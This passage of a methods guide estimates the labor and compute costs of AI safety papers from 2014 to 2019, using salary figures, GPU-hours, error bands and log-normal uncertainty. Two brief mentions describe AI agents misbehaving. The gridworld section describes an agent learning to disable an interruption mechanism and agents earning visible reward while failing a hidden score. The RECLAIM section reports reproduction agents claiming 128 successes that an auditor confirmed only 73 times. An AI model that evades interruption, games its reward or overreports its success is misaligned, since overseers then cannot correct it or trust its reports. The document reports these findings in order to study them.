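The estimator also has to check what kind of reproduction a figure refers to, because only a log of writing the code from the paper alone helps much in estimating the original labor. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, zroe1, who has struggled to replicate several safety papers, suggests that a junior researcher could spend 10 to 25 hours with a paper and confirm how solid its results are. That figure is for checking existing work, and is less than a tenth of the time Rahtz probably spent. Even grading a single attempt in *PaperBench*, a test of how well AI agents replicate machine learning papers,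 can take a human expert tens of hours.

Training time should be a separate entry. The learner with the 15-hour weeks put in about 360 hours over six months, half on prerequisites and half on implementing standard algorithms. They followed the example of Daniel Ziegler, later first author of the GPT-2 fine-tuning paper, who spent six full-time weeks reading and implementing key papers before OpenAI hired him. An outsider new to reinforcement learning would need roughly 1.4 to 2 extra engineer-months before starting. Christiano and colleagues had presumably done this learning years earlier, so the extra time belongs only in an estimate of how much labor their paper would have required from a newcomer.

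### Asking the authors

The alternative is to write to the authors. Only they know who worked full-time and when the project started, and one reply from the person who ran the experiments could be more useful than everything above.

The open-source surveys give some idea of the response rate to expect. Robles and colleagues sent 6,699 emails and received 1,028 responses, or 15%, ranging from 9% for OpenStack to 24% for Moodle. If six authors each had an independent 15% chance of replying, the chance of hearing from at least one would be a little over 60%. A personal message about a paper that someone is proud of should get a higher response rate than a mass mailing.

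The answers weren't always consistent. In the OpenStack survey, Robles and colleagues changed 7 of the 131 responses, mainly because people who reported at least 40 hours a week, mostly programming, had described themselves as part-time or occasional contributors. "Were you full-time on this?" is therefore a risky question to ask on its own. Robles and colleagues also asked for average weekly hours and the share of time spent coding, and showed each developer a chart of their own monthly commits to help them recall different phases of work. For a paper, the estimator could do something similar with whatever dates are available:

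- When did you first run an experiment that led to this paper?
- In each quarter after that, how many days a week did you work on it?
- What else were you working on at the time?
- Who did substantial work but isn't on the author list?

Those developers only had to remember the last six months, and nobody checked their answers against timesheets. Researchers who wrote a paper in 2017 would have to remember back almost a decade. They can probably still say which two people did most of the work, which would remove much of the uncertainty about FTE shares. Their estimates of hours should have a wide range, and independent answers from two authors are better than one answer.

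### The labor bill for the running example

Without replies from the authors, the estimate for the running example is 15 engineer-months, with a range of 7 to 25. Fifteen engineer-months is about 2,600 hours, at least 40 times as long as all the labeling took.

The cost of labor depends on who did the work. Cottier and colleagues model base salaries of $140,000 to $160,000 a year, add 25% to 40% for taxes and benefits, and add $35,000 to $490,000 in equity (company shares). Their median total is $330,000. They took these figures from two pay websites, one of them for its data on Google software engineers, and warn that the estimate may be particularly unreliable for OpenAI in its early years because it is unclear how to value the equity. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017 and had no shares to offer, so it makes sense to leave equity out for its staff, which gives about $200,000 a year.

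Cottier and colleagues use 2023 dollars, so both figures also need converting to the prices of the time. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2017 and 2023, which makes the figures roughly $160,000 without equity and $265,000 with it in 2017 dollars. This adjustment is crude because pay for AI researchers may not have followed consumer prices, and actual salary records from 2016 and 2017 would be better. The table adds a graduate student at an assumed $50,000 a year, including overhead, to show what a university group might have paid.

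| Who does the work | Cost per year | 7 months | 15 months | 25 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student (assumed) | $50,000 | $29,000 | $63,000 | $104,000 |
| Industry researcher, no equity | $160,000 | $93,000 | $200,000 | $333,000 |
| Industry researcher, with equity | $265,000 | $155,000 | $331,000 | $552,000 |

At industry pay, the central estimate for labor is $200,000 to $331,000, which is 13 to 22 times the $15,000 estimated for computing. Errors in the inputs are unlikely to make computing the larger cost, because even the lowest industry labor estimate, $93,000, is nearly twice the highest computing estimate, $49,000. At graduate-student pay, the central labor estimate is about four times the computing estimate, and the two are comparable only if labor is near the bottom of its range and computing is near the top.

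Labor is a much smaller share of the cost for large language models than for the running example. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, staff costs, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost. In the running example, labor is more than 90% of the combined cost of labor and computing at rental prices. If hardware is priced at its amortized cost, as Cottier and colleagues do, computing drops to about $1,600 and labor rises to over 99%.

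The time shares therefore affect the total cost more than anything about the GPUs does. Replacing 20% each with the uneven split adds 5 to 11 engineer-months, or $72,000 to $144,000 at the lower industry rate. That is more than the high estimate for computing, including all the unpublished runs.

High wages also justify paying more for computing that saves time. Rahtz preferred FloydHub to the cheaper Compute Engine because FloydHub came with drivers and libraries installed and archived every run. At list prices, FloydHub cost him about $100 more. An industry researcher at $160,000 a year costs about $77 an hour, so the extra $100 would be worth paying if it saved 80 minutes. Rahtz lost "a good few hours" to driver versions on Compute Engine.

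### Labor inside shared tools

None of these figures include the labor of building the tools. Christiano and colleagues used TensorFlow, Google's library for building and training neural networks, and OpenAI Gym, which gives agents a standard way to interact with games and simulated robots. They also relied on existing reinforcement learning algorithms and probably had coworkers with working code for them. The researchers' own employers paid for some of this labor. Leaving it out understates the work behind the paper and wrongly suggests that the same experiment would have taken as little work a few years earlier.

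Dividing a tool's engineer-months among the papers that used it underestimates the labor each paper would have needed without the tool. Suppose a library took 100 engineer-months to build and 500 papers used it. Each paper's share is 0.2 engineer-months, or less than a working week. A group running its experiment before the library came out would have needed more than a week to build the parts it required, and how much more would depend on the experiment, not on how many papers later used the library.

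It is more useful to ask what an outsider would have had to rebuild on the date in question. A public tool costs nothing beyond the time to learn and install it. A private one, such as a laboratory's agent code or its interface for collecting human judgments, costs whatever it takes to write a replacement. For an estimate set in an earlier year, tools that nobody had released yet count as private. (For the total cost of a whole field, each tool should simply appear once, as a project in its own right.)

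A rough figure for agent code comes from *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, whose learner spent about 180 hours, or one engineer-month, implementing standard algorithms after learning the prerequisites. That would add only 7% to the central estimate for the running example, but homemade agent code probably adds more labor than that. Rahtz warns that when the algorithm is part of a larger system, its author can never be sure whether a failure comes from the algorithm or from the rest of the system. A group without trusted agent code therefore has to write it and also spend longer debugging the rest of the project, which already took most of Rahtz's time.

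## Checking an estimate and stating its error

The estimates so far contain assumptions that only the original researchers could confirm. In one well-known case, the researchers checked an outside estimate of their work and found it 88 times too high.

### The architecture search that cost far less than outsiders thought

A neural architecture search trains thousands of candidate network designs and keeps the best ones. Researchers at Google ran one in 2018 and found a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search had emitted about 284 tonnes of CO2. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of 3.2 tonnes, based on better information because the people who ran the search were among its authors.

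Strubell and colleagues started from the reported 979 million training steps. They multiplied these by the time per step for a full-size Transformer on eight P100s, which took 84 hours for 300,000 steps:

$$979{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{84}{300{,}000} \times 8 \approx 2{,}190{,}000 \text{ P100-hours}$$

But the search had used a smaller model as a stand-in, with an eighth as many tokens per step, and the researchers only scaled up the winning designs afterwards. The smaller model took 12 hours for 100,000 steps, and the smaller batch fits on one P100:

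$$979{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{12}{100{,}000} \times 1 \approx 117{,}000 \text{ P100-hours}$$

The first figure is 18.7 times the second, with a factor of 2.3 from the model and 8 from the batch. This is the entire error in GPU-hours. The remaining factor of about 5 in the 88 applies only to energy and emissions. It arises because Google used its own more efficient TPU processors in a data center with less overhead than average, which doesn't change how many hours the search would have taken on P100s.

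Strubell and colleagues did not have the information they needed for their estimate. Patterson and colleagues agree that the details were scattered across several subsections of the search paper, and they acknowledge the "considerable effort" Strubell and colleagues made.

Later papers made a second, less excusable mistake. According to *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022), some of them mistook the cost of the whole search for the cost of training the one model it found. They reported two million GPU-hours and millions of dollars for a model that takes 120 TPU-hours, or about $40, to train.

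Both mistakes concern what the researchers ran, and the same kind of mistake is possible with a small safety paper. In the running example, the rental price is uncertain by a factor of less than two, but a mistake about the runs can cause a larger error. Assuming that the 410 robotics runs each took a day on a K80, like the Atari runs, would triple the published total, from about 4,700 to 14,500 K80-hours. Counting only the seven Atari runs with human feedback would give 168 K80-hours, which is too low by a factor of 28.

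### Checks that need no new experiments

The easiest check is to estimate the same quantity by two methods that share as few assumptions as possible. For the Transformer's training compute, Epoch AI counts operations from the network's layers and gets $7.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, while Patterson and colleagues multiply measured speed by training time and get $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.3, which is good agreement and tolerable for most purposes.

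The same comparison would have exposed the problem with the architecture search. In their 2020 summary, Strubell and colleagues list it twice, once as 274,120 hours on eight P100s and once as 32,623 hours on a single TPU. The P100 estimate comes to 67 times as many processor-hours, although the TPU's advertised speed is only about 2.4 times the P100's. No plausible difference in utilization could explain the rest of the gap. But both estimates use the same count of 979 million steps, so comparing them would not have caught an error in that number.

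A large disagreement can also show what an estimate left out, as it did with the reward predictors in the Atari runs.

The next step is to compare the total with the hardware the group is known to have had. A university group with eight GPUs has about 70,000 GPU-hours a year if they run constantly, so an estimate of 200,000 for a one-year project must be wrong. The running example passed this check earlier, since even its high estimate needed only 17 or 18 machines. The check is much weaker for a large company. Two million P100-hours would have occupied 200 processors for 15 months, but Google could have used several thousand and finished within weeks.

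Released code and logs come third. Scripts may list every condition and seed, and a log with timestamps shows how long each run took. But a configuration file may contain defaults that the authors changed before the final experiments. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce results from 100 recent conference papers. For 7 of these papers, a setting in the released configuration file or model description differed from the one in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues also needed to know how much computing each experiment required, but could take the figure directly from the paper in only 20 cases.

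If the estimate still depends on a guess, the estimator should ask the authors. Memories of working hours from a decade ago are unreliable, but people are more likely to remember whether they searched with a small model or a large one. Sending the calculation with its assumptions listed and asking which are wrong probably works best. One such exchange about the architecture search could have removed the factor of 18.7. Authors sometimes help with such requests. In its acknowledgments, *PaperBench* thanks the researchers whose papers it uses for clarifying their methods and sharing additional materials.

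Authors may not have complete records of their own compute. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* states that complete timing records for the project are unavailable, so it estimates the GPU-hours for its 2,160 main training runs from the timings of other runs. The estimate is 260 to 415 GPU-hours, excluding failed attempts.

### Rerunning one condition

The last check is to rerun one condition, preferably for a few minutes rather than to the end. This can recover anything that depends on the code and not on the machine, such as the number of steps, operations per step and batch size. It can also show how conditions compare, which in the running example would help settle whether agents that learn from the true reward finish much sooner.

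A rerun on new hardware can't directly recover the original hours, and converting the new time using advertised speeds is unreliable even for large networks. The advertised speed of the TPU in the architecture search is 2.4 times that of a P100, but Patterson and colleagues measured a ratio of 4.3 for the Transformer and 5.2 for the Evolved Transformer. The conversion would be worse for an Atari agent, which spends most of its time waiting for CPUs. A better option is to borrow or rent the original type of GPU, with a similar number of CPUs. No rerun can recover the hours spent on abandoned experiments.

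Old code may not run at all. One agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested failed even on several papers from 2025, because some software packages had no ready-made version for the cluster's processors. Code from 2017 depends on older libraries, and replacing them can change both its speed and its results.

AI agents can now do part of this work, and the attempts are cheap. The agents in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 per attempt on average, including H100 time at $2 an hour, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. Their success depended heavily on what the original authors had released:

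| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Most papers from 2014–2019 belong in the last row. The four agents together succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts there. If those attempts cost as much as the others, each success cost about $124. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents might succeed more often at a higher price per attempt.

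Costs in other tests were of the same order of magnitude. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), agents rebuilt PaperBench papers from scratch with one GPU for up to 24 hours, and average costs ranged from $5 to $55 per paper. On a benchmark that supplies the papers' released code, the most accurate agent listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) got 51% of 45 papers right for $412, or about $9 per paper. Salunkhe and colleagues report that newer models have nearly saturated that benchmark.

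An estimator can time an experiment by running the right code for a while, without fully reproducing the paper. But someone has to confirm that it was the right code. The agents in *RECLAIM* claimed success 128 times, while the auditor, a separate language model that checked their logs and outputs, confirmed 73. At the industry salary used earlier, an hour of a researcher's time costs about $77, so having a researcher read the logs could easily cost more than the attempt.

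### Bands for a single estimate

After these checks, the estimator still has to say how far off the figure could be. Epoch AI sorts the entries in its database into three bands, each meant as a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The authors report the value, or only the utilization is assumed |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | A more important detail is missing |
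| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are largely guesses |

Epoch writes its error bands as ±3x, ±10x and ±31x, which are factors to divide and multiply by. An estimate of 900 GPU-hours in the ±3x band therefore means 300 to 2,700. Epoch's example for the ±10x band is MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one V100. The MedBERT paper doesn't report the number format or whether training used the V100's specialized matrix units, which could change the compute by a factor of four.

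In the running example, a single Atari run fits the top band because the authors report the machine and the approximate time. The project total belongs in the middle band because nobody reported the unpublished runs.

These bands cover only the uncertainty that the estimator knows about. For the architecture search, the number of steps and the time per step came from published papers, so an estimator following Epoch's rules might well have chosen "Confident", yet the true GPU-hours were outside even the "Likely" band. Listing the assumptions next to the interval is therefore useful, because a reader who knows better can correct them.

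The estimator should also state what kind of range they are giving. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* gives a range of 260 to 415 GPU-hours, which describes two scenarios for how the runs shared their GPUs, and explicitly says that the range isn't a confidence interval.

### Combining several uncertain inputs

The cost of a whole project is a product:

$$\text{cost} = \text{runs} \times \text{hours per run} \times \text{development multiplier} \times \text{price per hour}$$

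Each input can be wrong by some factor, and these factors multiply. The log-normal distribution, used earlier for the authors' time shares, suits this situation because it treats "twice as high" and "half as high" as equally large errors. If an input has a 90% range from $a$ to $b$, its median is $\sqrt{ab}$, and its spread $\sigma$ follows from the range in the same way as before. The median of the product is the product of the medians. If the errors are independent, the spreads combine as

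$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \sigma_4^2}$$

The total is more uncertain than any single input, but less uncertain than if all the errors pointed the same way. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, not 4.

The ranges for the Atari part of the running example are illustrative. The range for the number of runs allows for roughly one more or one fewer synthetic condition per game, and the range for hours allows for some rounding in "about a day". The multiplier keeps its earlier range of 1.5 to 10, treated here as a 90% range. The price ranges from the authors' $700 a month to the rate implied by FloydHub's CPU prices.

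| Input | 90% range | Median | $\sigma$ | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published runs | 175–220 | 196 | 0.07 | 1% |
| Hours per run | 18–32 | 24 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Development multiplier | 1.5–10 | 3.9 | 0.58 | 84% |
| Price per machine-hour | $0.96–1.70 | $1.28 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Project cost | $8,300–66,000 | $23,000 | 0.63 | |

The variance is $\sigma^2$, and the shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The interval follows from the total spread:

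$$\$23{,}300 \times e^{\pm 1.645 \times 0.63} \approx \$8{,}300 \text{ to } \$66{,}000$$

This median is higher than the earlier central estimate of $15,000, which used the authors' own price and a multiplier of 3. A log-normal multiplier with a range of 1.5 to 10 has a median of 3.9. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the width of the interval.

Multiplying all four low ends, and then all four high ends, would give $4,500 to $120,000. That is much too wide for a 90% interval if the inputs are independent, because all four would have to be at the same extreme to reach either end. They may not be fully independent, though, because a machine with more CPUs costs more per hour but probably finishes sooner. Errors in price and hours may therefore partly cancel out.

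Most of the uncertainty in the project cost comes from the multiplier. Knowing the other three inputs exactly would reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of 2.8 to 2.6, while knowing the multiplier exactly would reduce it to 1.5. One reply from an author about how many runs the team launched in total would reduce it more than any amount of research into 2017 cloud prices.

The factor of 2.8 barely qualifies for Epoch's "Confident" band, which seems too generous when the ends of the multiplier's range come from only two projects. If that range were 1.2 to 20, the project estimate would be uncertain by a factor of about 4.3, which probably better reflects how much anyone can know about unpublished runs without the authors' logs.

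When costs are added instead, the largest one contributes most of the error in dollars. Labor is the largest part of the running example's combined cost, so the first question for the authors is who worked on the paper and for how long.

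## Estimated costs across safety papers, 2014 to 2019

For nine safety papers from 2014 to 2019, the estimated rental cost of the published runs ranges from about $20 to about $200,000. Some of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, but errors of that size are far too small to explain a 10,000-fold range.

Four of the papers are about adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) and *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

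The other five are about agents and language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested agents on small grid puzzles. The other four are the running example, the human oversight experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the Atari follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, and the GPT-2 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. Two more papers from 2019 would have suited the list, one on activation atlases (a way to visualize what an image classifier has learned) and one on Safety Gym (a set of simulated robot tasks with safety constraints). The table omits them because any figure for their computing would have been a guess.

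GPU-hours and costs cover published runs only, and costs use list prices from around the date of each paper. The P100 and V100 prices exclude CPUs and memory, so those costs are slightly low. Engineer-months are estimated at 2.5 per author, based on the running example's central estimate of 15 for six authors. This rule is crude and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The error factor applies to the GPU-hours and follows Epoch AI's bands.

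| Paper | Hardware | GPU-hours | Rental cost | Label hours | Engineer-months | Error factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | One GPU (assumed) | 30 | $20 | 0 | 8 | 10 | Layer size reported; training length and runs assumed |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | CPUs (assumed) | 0, but 400 core-hours | $25 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Steps and seeds reported; speed assumed |
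| Saunders and colleagues, 2017 | K80 machine (assumed) | 540 | $500 | 14 | 10 | 10 | Run time and human time reported; seeds assumed |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Titan X | 250 | $700 | 0 | 13 | 3 | Networks reported; run time from a later paper |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | K80 machine | 4,700 | $4,900 | 39–65 | 15 | 3 | Run time and seeds reported; some conditions assumed |
| Kannan and colleagues, 2018 | 53 P100s | 24,000 | $35,000 | 0 | 8 | 3 | Hardware and run time reported |
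| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | P100 (assumed) | 54,000 | $79,000 | 128 | 15 | 10 | Steps and seeds reported; run time assumed |
| Xie and colleagues, 2018 | 128 V100s | 80,000 | $200,000 | 0 | 13 | 3 | Hardware and run time reported |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | V100s | 20,000, without GPT-2 | $50,000 | 4,000–21,000 | 20 | 10 | Model and episodes reported; utilization assumed |

The label hours for Ziegler and colleagues cover all their models and the final comparisons, assuming no two models shared labels. At $20 an hour, the labels would have cost $80,000 to $420,000, so theirs is the only paper in the table where labeling probably cost more than computing.

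### Filling in missing run times

The estimate for Goodfellow and colleagues comes from an operation count. They trained on a mixture of normal and altered images, using an attack with a single step, and the network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Their larger network had 1,600 units per layer, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. With two layers and five sums per unit (both assumed), a forward pass takes about $3.8 \times 10^7$ FLOP. Making the altered image and training on both versions takes the equivalent of six forward passes, so one epoch of 60,000 images needs

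$$6 \times (3.8 \times 10^7) \times 60{,}000 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP}$$

An average 2014 GPU would finish one epoch in about ten seconds at 40% utilization. Even 1,000 epochs would take less than three hours, and ten such runs would take about 30 hours.

The run times for the paper by Mądry and colleagues come from measurements by Shafahi and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues trained a narrow and a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways. The wide network takes about 13 hours to train on normal images, 24 against a one-step attack and 90 against the seven-step attack. A second copy of the robust network, used to generate attacks on the first, takes about another 90 hours. The narrow networks add perhaps 13 hours in total.

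They also restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five images per dataset to see whether different starting points lead to equally strong attacks. This probably took about 20 GPU-hours for the CIFAR-10 networks. With the small MNIST networks, the total is about 250. The big cloud providers rented out K80s, not Titan Xs, in mid-2017, so the table prices this as 800 K80-hours. Mądry and colleagues thank Wojciech Matusik, who is not an author, for providing their computing resources.

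Saunders and colleagues ran their agents for another 12 to 24 hours after the person stopped watching. On three games, they compared blocking, a penalty for catastrophes, and no oversight. With three seeds for each combination, that would make 27 runs. They also tested the trained classifier on several other Pong agents, including one they had rewarded for causing catastrophes. Rounding up to 30 runs, at the midpoint of 18 hours each, gives 540 machine-hours.

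Ibarz and colleagues have the most runs of the Atari papers. They compared three main setups (comparisons alone, comparisons with demonstrations, and both with automatic labels), each with four amounts of feedback, on nine games with three runs each:

$$9 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 324 \text{ runs}$$

A version with only 20% of the demonstrations adds 108 runs if it also used all four amounts, and the human-labeled runs add 18, for a total of 450. The hours per run are much less certain. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, as in the running example, where a run took a day. But Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm, which stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Google researchers estimate that a similar agent called Rainbow needs about five days per game on a P100. The 450 runs would have taken 54,000 GPU-hours at that speed, or about 11,000 at one day each.

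### A gridworld study on a desktop

Leike and colleagues built nine puzzles on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent learns from a visible reward, while the researchers keep a second, hidden score that reflects what they want. In one puzzle, the shortest path crosses a cell that stops the agent half the time, but the agent can detour to press a button that disables it. One of the two agents they tested, A2C, learned to press the button. In four other puzzles, both agents earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score.

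Estimating the cost of "AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al., 2017) starts with counting the training runs. The paper has nine puzzles, one of which has three rooms with a separately trained agent in each, so there are 11 training tasks. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow on all 11 and A2C on 10, and they trained a variant of Rainbow on the remaining task. That makes 22 combinations of task and agent, each with 20 seeds, or 440 runs. The figure captions mention only 15 seeds because the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so an estimate based on the captions would give only 330 runs.

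Each run lasts 1 million timesteps. The Rainbow agent's network has two layers of 100 units, and a forward pass takes at most about 160,000 FLOP. At every second timestep, the agent trains on 64 stored examples. Each of these costs about five forward passes, including two to compute the target, so one run needs

$$10^6 \times (1 + 32 \times 5) \times 160{,}000 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP}$$

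This is about 1/700 of the arithmetic for one Atari run in the running example. A 2014 GPU could theoretically do it in 20 seconds. As in the Atari runs, overhead takes far longer than the arithmetic, so the estimator needs a plausible speed in steps per second. At 300 steps per second on one CPU core, a run takes 56 minutes, and all 440 runs take about 400 core-hours.

The speed is plausibly between 100 and 1,000 steps per second, which gives 120 to 1,200 core-hours. *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2021) provides some independent support for the lower half of the core-hour range. It reports that agents of this kind learn simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in 10 to 20 minutes. At that rate, 440 consecutive runs would take 73 to 147 hours.

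An eight-core desktop could finish 400 core-hours of work in just over two days, and the same work would cost about $25 at FloydHub's CPU price. Leike and colleagues write that getting the agents to learn even the visible reward well took quite a bit of tuning, so the project total must be higher. If it was ten times the published total, the desktop would need about three weeks.

Eight authors designed the puzzles, chose the hidden scores and wrote the software, which probably took more than a year of full-time work. Computing was a trivial part of the cost, even for a group of graduate students.

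### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues worked at a completely different scale. Their networks contain extra blocks that smooth out the noise an attack causes inside the network. They report that adversarial training on 128 V100s took about 38 hours for a 101-layer network without these blocks and 52 hours for a 152-layer one. The larger run therefore took

$$128 \times 52 = 6{,}656 \text{ V100-hours}$$

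At $2.49 per GPU-hour, that is almost $17,000 for a single model. Three differences from the CIFAR-10 training explain why it is so much more than 90 hours:

- Xie and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, or 141 million images, compared with 10 million for CIFAR-10.
- Their attack takes 30 steps instead of seven, which raises the cost per image from about 17 forward passes to 63.
- A forward pass takes about 1.7 times as many operations.

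Together, these factors make the ImageNet run about 90 times as large, or roughly 8,000 hours on a Titan X. A V100 is about 1.5 times as fast, so the predicted time is about 5,500 hours, within 20% of the reported figure.

The estimate of the published total counts 12 adversarially trained models in the paper: two plain networks, one with four additional standard blocks, one with blocks that do no smoothing, five with different smoothing methods, a version of one of those five with a layer removed, one with smoothing blocks throughout, and the network that won a 2018 competition. If 11 of them each took as many GPU-hours as the 152-layer network, the total is 78,000 V100-hours. Models trained on normal images add perhaps 2,000. A thirteenth adversarially trained model never learned anything, because its training was unstable without a particular connection.

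Kannan and colleagues give enough detail for a similar estimate. They used 53 P100s for about six days per model, or 7,600 GPU-hours. They trained three models against the multi-step attack and two others for comparison, using methods that needed less compute, which brings the total to about 24,000 GPU-hours. They write that they studied the third model with "the rest of our available computational resources", so even a Google team had used all the compute available to it.

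An ordinary university group could have trained one of these models, but only with difficulty. On eight V100s, the 152-layer network would have taken 35 days, and the whole set from Xie and colleagues would have taken more than a year. Such a group could hardly have bought the hardware either. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) prices a P100 at about $6,000, so the 53 cards that Kannan and colleagues used would have cost about $318,000. Both first authors were early-career researchers with access to a company's cluster, Cihang Xie as an intern at Facebook and Harini Kannan through Google's residency program.

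The cost of training a robust ImageNet model fell quickly, although the cheaper models defend against a weaker attack. In April 2019, Shafahi and colleagues trained one on four P100s in about two days, or roughly 200 GPU-hours, for under $300. Their method uses one backward pass for both the attack step and the network update. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, so the attack can improve with each repetition, and runs fewer epochs to compensate. On CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes instead of 5,418, and the network was about as robust.

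By December 2019, *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* needed only 97 hours on one 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU. Both of these ImageNet models defend against changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel, while Xie and colleagues allowed 16. However, Xie and colleagues tested their networks against attacks that must produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder for the attacker than producing any wrong answer. The savings are real, but because of these differences, a simple ratio of the papers' GPU-hours doesn't measure them.

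Some researchers kept using the expensive approach. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) followed the setup of Xie and colleagues and trained three models, each on 64 or 128 V100s for 78 to 94 hours. The three runs took about 28,000 V100-hours in total, or $69,000 at the same price.

### Pretrained models

The estimate for Ziegler and colleagues covers only their work on GPT-2 after OpenAI had trained it. The model had 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). Each run had 2 million episodes, in which the model wrote a short text, received a score and learned from it. Training on each text four times took as much compute as 12 forward passes. Writing the text, scoring it and comparing it with the original model's output took about four more.

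A summarization episode has up to 575 tokens, so at two operations per parameter per token, a run takes about

$$(2 \times 10^6) \times 575 \times 16 \times 2 \times (7.74 \times 10^8) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

Assuming 32-bit numbers and 30% utilization, each of the ten summarization models needed about 1,700 V100-hours. Together they account for 17,000 of the 20,000 hours in the table. The style models worked with much shorter texts and needed about 250 hours each. If OpenAI used 16-bit numbers throughout, all these figures could be several times too high.

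The cost of training GPT-2 itself is even less certain. Its training data was about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. By Epoch AI's rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data takes $4.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or about 2,700 V100-hours. Ten passes would take 27,000 V100-hours and cost about $68,000, somewhat more than the cost of everything Ziegler and colleagues later did with the model.

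Whether to include GPT-2's pretraining compute depends on what is being estimated. Epoch AI's database counts pretrained components as part of a model's training compute and records fine-tuning separately. That makes sense for measuring how much computation went into a model, but it would be misleading as an estimate of the compute needed to repeat the paper. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in August 2019, after which outsiders could download it for free. A few months earlier, they would have had to train a replacement or use a smaller version. A total for the field should count GPT-2 once, like any other shared tool.

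Fine-tuning a smaller model also takes less compute. The public code works only with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes running it on two GTX 1080 Tis, with smaller batches than OpenAI had used on eight V100s. A hobbyist can therefore use the method, but such a run does not replicate the published experiments.

### Comparison with Rainbow

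Rainbow, the agent that Leike and colleagues tried on their puzzles, came from mainstream reinforcement learning research. A team at DeepMind built it in 2017 by combining six improvements to the Deep Q-Network and tested it on 57 Atari games. Castro estimates the cost as

$$57 \text{ games} \times 5 \text{ runs} \times 120 \text{ hours} = 34{,}200 \text{ P100-hours}$$

or about $50,000 at the P100 price used here. This is about seven times the GPU-hours of the running example, on GPUs that are about three times as fast. A single Rainbow run on one Atari game takes 120 GPU-hours, while the same algorithm probably needs about one hour on one CPU core to learn a gridworld puzzle.

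Castro's figure is also a reconstruction. He assumes five runs per game because that is common practice for getting meaningful confidence bounds, so the original logs could show a different number. *Revisiting Rainbow* points out that the figure excludes tuning. The figure also covers only the full agent, although the original paper tested what each of the six components contributed. Removing each component in turn would add 41,000 GPU-hours even with one run per game. By the counting rule used for the safety papers, the Rainbow paper probably belongs near the top of the table, close to Xie and colleagues.

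The most compute-intensive safety papers used about as much computing as Rainbow, a prominent mainstream project from a large laboratory, while the 2017 safety papers in the table used much less. This doesn't show that safety research used less computing than other machine learning research, because many mainstream papers of the time needed far less than Rainbow.

Researchers also found ways to study the same questions with less compute. *Revisiting Rainbow* repeated the analysis on four simple control tasks and five miniature Atari games, on which agents train about ten times faster than on the real ones. It reached the same overall conclusion, although one component helped only in combination with another. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) came close to the original median score with a twentieth of the data and 7.5 hours of training on one GPU. An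 estimate based on that run time would understate the GPU-hours of the 2017 experiments by a factor of about 16.

### How much of the pattern survives the errors

The costs span a wide range even if the estimates contain large errors. If the estimate for Goodfellow and colleagues is ten times too low and the one for Xie and colleagues is three times too high, the costs would be $200 and $67,000, which still differ by a factor of more than 300. The order of the papers in between is much less reliable, and the Kannan, Ibarz and Ziegler papers could fall in any order.

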